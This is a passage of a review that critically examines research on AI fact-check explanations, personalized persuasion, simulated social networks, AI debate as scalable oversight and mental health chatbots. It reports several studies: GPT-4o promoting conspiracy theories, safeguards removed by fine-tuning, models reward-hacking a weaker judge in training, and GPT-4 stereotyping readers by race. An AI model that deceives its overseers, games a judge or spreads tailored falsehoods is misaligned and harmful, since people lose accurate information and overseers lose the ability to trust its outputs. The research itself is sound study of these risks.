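"Accuracy" here means agreeing with a verdict that participants had just read, and the verdict was always correct. The gains therefore measure how readily people accept a correct label, and the experiment cannot show how they would respond to a wrong one. Explanations helped more than the label alone, but a sentence saying only that an AI model had checked the claim worked almost as well as GPT-4's account of the facts. Much of the explanations' benefit may therefore come from naming a source. The "after" figures also cover only people who chose to click the button.

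With three of the five pop-ups, including GPT-4's, participants shared more false posts than before. Gabriel and colleagues suggested that some shared posts because they wanted to check the story with people they trusted. That is possible, but the sharing figures are too noisy to explain with confidence. Before anyone saw a pop-up, the sharing rate ranged from 2.4% to 9.6% across groups, a gap about as large as the biggest change in the table. Participants also had to react to three posts, which may have produced shares that would not happen on a real site.

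GPT-4's explanations were less sound than their effect suggests. A master's student who was not a co-author read all 373 and judged that 24% used faulty reasoning, even though the prompt had given GPT-4 the right verdict. Replacing that reader with automatic measures would have been risky. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues planted factual errors in summaries of news and conversations and tested ten such measures on them. Two versions of the ROUGE score sometimes rose as the errors increased. Measures that answer questions about the text did better, but their results depended on the choice of questions.

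In a second experiment, the team told GPT-4 to write explanations for a reader of a particular education, gender, race, age and political leaning. One explanation, for a young, conservative, "uneducated" White man, included "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate." The team guessed participants' attributes from their answers to opinion questions and compared the guesses with what participants said about themselves. An explanation counted as aligned if at least 40% of the attributes matched. Participants rated aligned explanations as slightly more helpful (2.90 on a four-point scale) than general ones (2.71) or misaligned ones (2.61).

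The team also measured accuracy, with 157 people and 150 claims. Accuracy was 85.9% with aligned explanations and 76.7% in the comparison group, but the paper's introduction says that group saw "misaligned" explanations, while its results section says "non-personalized" ones. If the introduction is right, the test shows that explanations aimed at the wrong reader work badly, not that personalized explanations beat good general ones. General explanations from GPT-4 had reached 93.9% in the first experiment, although with different participants and claims. The 40% rule for alignment is also loose, since a liberal White man could count as aligned with a text written for a conservative White man.

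Personalization also changed GPT-4's style in ways that suggest stereotypes. It wrote least formally for Black readers and used much harder language for "educated" readers than for "uneducated" ones.

### Personalized persuasion and false claims

If tailoring an explanation to its reader makes it more persuasive, propagandists can tailor lies in the same way. Gabriel and colleagues called personalization a "double-edged sword" and warned of fake news campaigns against particular groups or individuals. They asked for research on the risk and for cooperation among policymakers, researchers and engineers, but did not test how well personalized falsehoods persuade. Three years earlier, *Misinfo Reaction Frames* had mentioned a similar risk but did not treat it as imminent, partly because models of the time could easily detect misinformation they had written. Tailored falsehoods have since become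 a separate line of research, according to *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a 2026 survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues.

The best evidence on the objection comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an LLM instructed to argue either for or against it. With the standard GPT-4o, a 2024 model, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 11.9 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

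Some other results were more encouraging. When the team instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall in belief stayed near 11 points. A later conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

In these conversations the model answered each person's own reasons, so the results do not isolate the effect of tailoring a text to someone's race or politics. They are evidence against the hope that true claims are always more persuasive when a model is free to lie. Protection then depends on how companies train and instruct their models, and on whether users can remove the safeguards. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards through further training. This version changed beliefs about as much as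 the standard version, which had complied with nearly every request to promote a conspiracy theory.

### AI-written corrections since MisinfoEval

Newer studies mostly support the finding that AI-written corrections can work. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), conversations with an LLM reduced people's belief in their most strongly held financial misconception by about 30 points more (on a scale from −100 to 100) than their belief in neutral statements. The effect lasted. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found that people who received personalized replies from a bot moved further toward the truth than a control group. The paper attributes this to the bot's presence, so it is unclear how much the personalization added.

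X lets users attach Community Notes to misleading posts, and it shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an LLM system write 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

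A smaller share of AI notes than human notes appeared publicly (13.1% compared with 18.0%), partly because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many would appear publicly was not significant. The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true. Human contributors still decide which notes appear, whoever wrote them, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

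### A simulated social network

Experiments on real platforms are slow, and researchers rarely control the rules. Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, with Gabriel as last author, replaced the users with LLM agents. Each agent has a persona that covers traits such as age, politics and hobbies. It follows other agents, reads a feed, and can like, share, comment on or flag posts. It also has a memory, and the program decides whether a past event is still relevant with a simple formula:

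$\text{relevance} = \min(1,\ 0.5 + 0.1k) \times \max(0,\ d - 0.1\,\Delta t)$

Here *k* is the number of words in the memory that appear on a list including "love", "failed" and "friend", *d* is the previous decay value, which starts at 1, and *Δt* is the number of days since the agent last used the memory. The agent ignores any memory that scores below 0.3, so a memory with none of the listed words lasts four days unless the agent uses it again.

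The team started each run with 50 agents and made one post in ten false, using stories that the rating company NewsGuard had identified as false. It compared an unmoderated network with three moderation strategies. In the first, agents wrote and rated community notes. In the second, a separate LLM acted as a third-party fact-checker and removed posts it judged false with high confidence. The third was a hybrid of the two. The agents ran on GPT-4o (August 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The table gives the total likes, shares and comments on false posts, with the proportion of all engagement in parentheses.

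| Model | No moderation | Community notes | Third-party checks | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Liu and colleagues concluded that all three strategies suppressed misinformation and increased engagement with true posts, and that third-party checks were the most effective at building a healthy network. Engagement with true posts did rise in nearly every run, but their own results contradict their other conclusions. Under third-party checks, engagement with false posts rose about fivefold with DeepSeek-V3 and by more with the other two models. Only community notes lowered the false posts' share of engagement with all three models.

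With Claude, the third-party fact-checker did not correctly identify a single false post, yet engagement with true posts rose twelvefold. Removing falsehoods cannot explain that rise. The team suspected that agents hold back when they are unsure whether a post is true, so the presence of a fact-checker may have reassured them. It compared the result to a human study in which warnings on some headlines made people trust the unmarked ones more. The same effect would increase trust in any false posts the checker missed.

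False news did not spread faster than true news in the simulation, although large studies of real users have found that it does. Liu and colleagues attributed this to safety training, which makes commercial LLMs less likely to pass on doubtful content. The difference is a serious problem for a simulation of misinformation, because the agents lack the tendency that moderation is supposed to correct.

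To compare its agents with people, the team surveyed 204 Americans, built an agent from each person's answers, and showed the people and agents the same 30 posts. Average likes and comments per post did not differ significantly, but people shared slightly more than agents. In 14 of 52 demographic groups, people and agents differed on at least one kind of reaction, about twice as many groups as chance alone would produce. Similar averages do not show that each agent behaved like the person it was based on. Only about three of the 30 posts were false, so the comparison provides little evidence about misinformation.

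The agents' stated reasons also did not reliably indicate which posts became popular. In a separate run with 161 agents, the reasons usually matched the action in tone. Over 90% of the reasons for likes, shares, comments and follows were positive, compared with 13.5% of those for flagging a post. The agents said they acted on shared values, personal interests or the quality of information, but neither a post's topic nor its author's persona predicted how much engagement it received. Liu and colleagues suspected that agents copied earlier agents and that the feed kept promoting accounts that already had followers.

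Independent studies have found similar gaps. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) surveyed agents about their views and then had them talk in pairs. As expected, agents with similar views agreed more. But pairs who both liked something scored 4.8 out of 5 for agreement, while pairs who both disliked it scored only 2.6, even though shared dislike should unite people about as well. The study tested nine models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families of 2024 and 2025. MOSAIC used much larger models, which may behave more consistently. Two other studies compared LLMs directly with people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used 391 participants who read arguments on three topics, and *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) used three surveys on belief in misinformation and willingness to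 share it. In the second study, the simulated respondents gave too much weight to attitudes and too little to people's social networks, which are central to how stories spread.

According to SRI, Gabriel's January 2026 talk in Toronto covered the limits of replicating human evaluation with AI agents, with *MOSAIC* as suggested reading. A simulation like *MOSAIC* can inexpensively identify possible side effects of a moderation rule, such as fact-checks making users too trusting of unchecked posts. An experiment with people is needed to find out whether real users react that way, and how strongly.

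## AI debate and mental health chatbots

In talks in Toronto in January 2026 and at the University of Southern California that April, Gabriel described a "growing disconnect between scalability and safety" in LLMs. Companies already use the models to choose what people see on social media and to offer mental health support, and she asked what happens when the models fail. According to the notices from SRI and USC CAIS, she proposes a "community-grounded approach" that brings AI systems closer to the people who use them. Both talks began with her group's work on how AI agents change the beliefs of biased users, and the April talk ended with mental health chatbots. Her group has also tested how well models' safeguards hold up over long conversations.

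### The debate experiment

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems on questions they cannot easily check themselves. In one such method, AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Proponents hope that competing debaters will expose each other's falsehoods, because a lie should be harder to defend than to refute. Gabriel took up the subject at NYU.

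A judge with strong opinions might ignore even a good refutation. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, with Gabriel as last author, tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using 121 claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The team chose claims that would sound plausible whether true or false. For example, someone who trusts masks in general could easily misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

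The team selected 68 judges from 650 candidates in the United States. Half held mainstream beliefs about Covid-19, and half were skeptics who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. In each session, a judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time. In both conditions, the judge then answered again.

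GPT-4o could cite web sources for its side, but the judges could not read those sources. The adviser's instructions put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap between final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points |
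| Skeptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The "+15.2% accuracy" the abstract gives for mainstream judges is the difference between their final accuracy with debate (71.1%) and with consultancy (55.9%), not their improvement from debate. Debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 points and skeptics' by 7.0. The difference between debate and consultancy is smaller for skeptics because consultancy raised their accuracy but lowered that of mainstream judges.

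The 4.7-point gap for skeptics was not statistically significant. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2, although a figure caption has "p < 0.01". A separate test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Debate was better at protecting answers that were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, which the team measured with the Brier score:

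$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$

Here *c* is the judge's confidence as a fraction, and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. It worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser, and this was a worse score than always reporting 50%.

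The design's biggest weakness is that the team did not assign judges to the two conditions at random. All 68 did consultancy first. The team then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before consultancy, so they probably did not know much more about Covid-19. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, which could explain part of the 10-point gap.

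The sources may also have made the correct answers easier to defend. The team found plenty of pages supporting the correct answers but often had to search unreliable sites for pages supporting the false ones. A debater defending a falsehood would be harder to beat on a subject with more convincing misinformation.

### Debate compared with a reliable adviser

The result also depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. The paper lists accuracy separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer. By our own calculation from its session counts, judges' final accuracy was about 84% when the adviser was right and about 37% when it was wrong:

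$\frac{135 \times 0.896 + 83 \times 0.747}{218} \approx 0.84 \qquad \frac{90 \times 0.189 + 140 \times 0.493}{230} \approx 0.37$

In each fraction, the first term covers sessions where the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer, and the second covers sessions where it disagreed. Before the conversation, about 61% or 62% of judges were right in both cases. A correct adviser therefore raised accuracy by about 22 points, much more than debate did, and a wrong one lowered it by about as much.

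Debate beats an adviser that is wrong half the time, but this does not show that it beats a reliable one. If judges' accuracy after right advice and after wrong advice stayed the same, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would bring them to the same 70.1% accuracy as debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 79%. These figures are rough, since people might follow an adviser more closely once they learned to trust it.

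Testing against an unreliable adviser still makes sense because scalable oversight is for situations in which nobody knows whether the AI is telling the truth, and an average over reliable advisers would hide the damage from a deceptive one. The comparison is also common. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments with both human and LLM judges favored debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

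*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. The adviser argued for an answer it had worked out itself, and debate added a critic that could agree or disagree. On programming problems and logic puzzles, the critic raised a weaker AI judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

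The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But their results show that debate can beat an adviser that nobody has forced to lie, at least when the judges are AIs and a program can check the answers.

### AI judges and newer evidence

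Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. When they gave it personas with the human judges' demographics and Covid-19 beliefs, it was 78.5% accurate after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% accurate when they did not. Human judges were 70.1% accurate, and GPT-4o without a persona was 69.8% accurate. The team suggested that judges with personas could help supervise the most advanced models.

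It is unclear why a persona would help. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one, so the persona did not make it decide more like the people it imitated. In consultancy, the persona prompts also contained rules about what counts as verified evidence, so the persona was not the only change.

The paper's stated limitations are that the conversations were controlled simulations, that the judges did not represent the American population, and that every claim was either true or false. The team also left open whether the findings would hold for other subjects. It tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

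Carro, Mester and colleagues have since tested people on other subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for them. Each of the 507 participants was in only one condition, so practice in one could not affect another. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

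This is good support for the main finding of Gabriel's group, but the 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the team had arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. People who had guessed wrong could improve just by guessing again. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also low for anyone hoping to rely on such judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, reached 65.3%.

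Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges instructed to hold particular beliefs were about as accurate as people, without the advantage that personas had given GPT-4o in the Covid-19 study. The two studies used different models and claims, so this is not an exact replication, but the 78.5% result now looks specific to one setup.

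Debate may be more useful for training models than for advising people. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when a judge approves its answer, and it can learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on math problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed accurate for longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

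Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favored length, so competition alone did not lead the judge to the truth.

Gabriel was fifth of six authors on a study of another training problem, scarce or unreliable feedback. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) found that models whose training scores quickly reached their maximum tended to memorize answers. It also found that first training a model on worked-out reasoning helped it learn skills that carried over to new problems.

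### Empathy and race in mental health support

Gabriel's work on mental health began with a comparison of GPT-4 and ordinary Reddit users. For *Can AI Relate* (2024), Gabriel, Puri and colleagues collected 12,513 posts and their replies from 26 mental health forums. They said they did not endorse LLMs for psychotherapy but wanted to test systems that hospitals and companies were already trying out.

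Two licensed clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 posts without knowing which came from GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 higher scores than people for emotional warmth (0.86 and 1.11, compared with 0.23 and 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 2) and for exploring the poster's feelings. Scores for understanding the poster's experience were similar. On a five-point scale for encouraging positive change, GPT-4 averaged 3.08 and 3.13, compared with 2.08 and 2.31 for people.

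The paper's introduction describes GPT-4 as 48% better at encouraging change. That figure matches only the first psychologist's ratings, while the second psychologist's ratings give about 35%. The comparison was also with untrained strangers, who had little reason to write like a therapist, so the ratings do not show that GPT-4 could replace a therapist. One of the psychologists found its replies too direct.

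The team then looked for differences by race. It had GPT-4 guess each writer's race from the post, and a co-author who checked 100 posts agreed with 94% of the guesses. GPT-4 labeled the writers of 253 posts as Black, 58 as Asian and 47 as White, and could not guess the writer's race for another 520. Small classifiers then scored the empathy of GPT-4's replies to these posts.

GPT-4's replies to Black writers scored 2% to 13% lower on empathy than its replies to writers of unknown race, depending on the prompt. Gabriel and colleagues wrote in the abstract that Black writers received less empathy than any other group, but in the introduction they reported a slightly larger gap for Asian writers (5% to 17%). Replies from people on Reddit were also less empathetic to both groups, so GPT-4 may have reproduced a human pattern.

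Race may not have caused the difference, since the groups may have written about different problems or in different ways. To control for this, the team ran a second experiment with 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity. They added either a direct statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's average empathy score ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 across groups, while the average for people answering the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

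The gap in the real posts may therefore come mostly from what people wrote about or how they wrote it. Patients would still receive less empathetic replies, but the remedy would be different. If dialect was part of the cause, adding a sentence about race to a neutral post would not reveal it.

Telling GPT-4 to take the writer's race, gender and age into account seemed to help, and the team then found no significant differences in empathy between racial groups. The same instruction did not remove the differences with GPT-3.5. There were only 47 White and 58 Asian writers, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that GPT-4's replies were equally empathetic.

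These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, though it did not examine race. It presented the same 19 cases to 41 models as a clinician, a relative or the patient would describe them. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. Each role also had its own writing style, with misspellings for patients and clinical shorthand for clinicians, so style as well as role may have affected the answers.

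### Training a model on patients' preferences

Gabriel later supervised an attempt to build a better chatbot. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder within the past two years. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them. Respondents also rated active listening, trust, autonomy and support for changing on their own terms between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5 on average. The team itself added safety as a requirement.

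The patients did not rate the training examples. The team turned 150 of the surveys into personas and had GPT-5 play them. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts, and GPT-5 ranked the replies as each persona might. The team then trained Mistral to prefer the best replies to the worst, using a method called multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). With two goals, empathy and safety, the quantity that training tries to make small is:

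$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_e}\,\Delta_\pi - \frac{w_s}{w_e}\,\Delta_s\right)$

Δ<sub>π</sub> is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the more empathetic reply than that of the less empathetic one, and Δ<sub>s</sub> is how much safer the more empathetic reply is, according to a separate model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and the weights *w* set the importance of each goal (0.5 each here). If the more empathetic reply is also safer, *L* is larger and training favors that reply more strongly than it would if the reply were less safe.

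The team compared this training method with four others. GPT-5 played 50 personas held out of training and chose between pairs of replies to 600 new posts. The table shows how often it chose each model's replies over the others'.

| Training method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO, empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Both goals in a single formula | 70.8% | 62.7% |
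| Separate empathy and safety models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Copying empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Training for empathy alone produced the most empathetic model, but it was less safe than the model trained with MODPO. The MODPO model scored 16 points lower on empathy, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for greater safety in this setting.

The safety benefit was smaller when the team trained a model on safety and all five of the patients' criteria. That model won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, but its safety score of 52.3% was not significantly better than the untrained Mistral's 46.8%. The 62.6% in the paper's abstract therefore comes from the two-goal model, while the clinicians who checked the work saw replies from the six-goal model.

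Six licensed clinicians compared that model with the untrained Mistral on 100 posts, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, though by smaller margins on safety and overall preference. This check matters because GPT-5 had both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so Mistral might only have learned to write replies that GPT-5 rates highly.

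A majority of the clinicians preferred the trained model overall on 64 of the 100 posts, while GPT-5 preferred it on every post where the clinicians were not tied. Beikzadeh and colleagues reported that GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of those posts, slightly more often than an individual clinician did. But because GPT-5 always picked the trained model on these posts, this agreement doesn't show that it can tell a good reply from a bad one. The clinicians were also an uncertain standard, because they agreed with each other little more than chance would produce (0.048 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

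The patients' survey gives the project a firmer basis in the community than a general chatbot has, but GPT-5 made most of the later choices on the patients' behalf. The team reported that additional comparisons by online participants gave consistent results. Nobody tested whether the model's replies help people recover, or how it behaves over several conversations. The team suggested first using it to draft replies for therapists to review, and said that any deployment would need a way to detect crises and refer them to a person.
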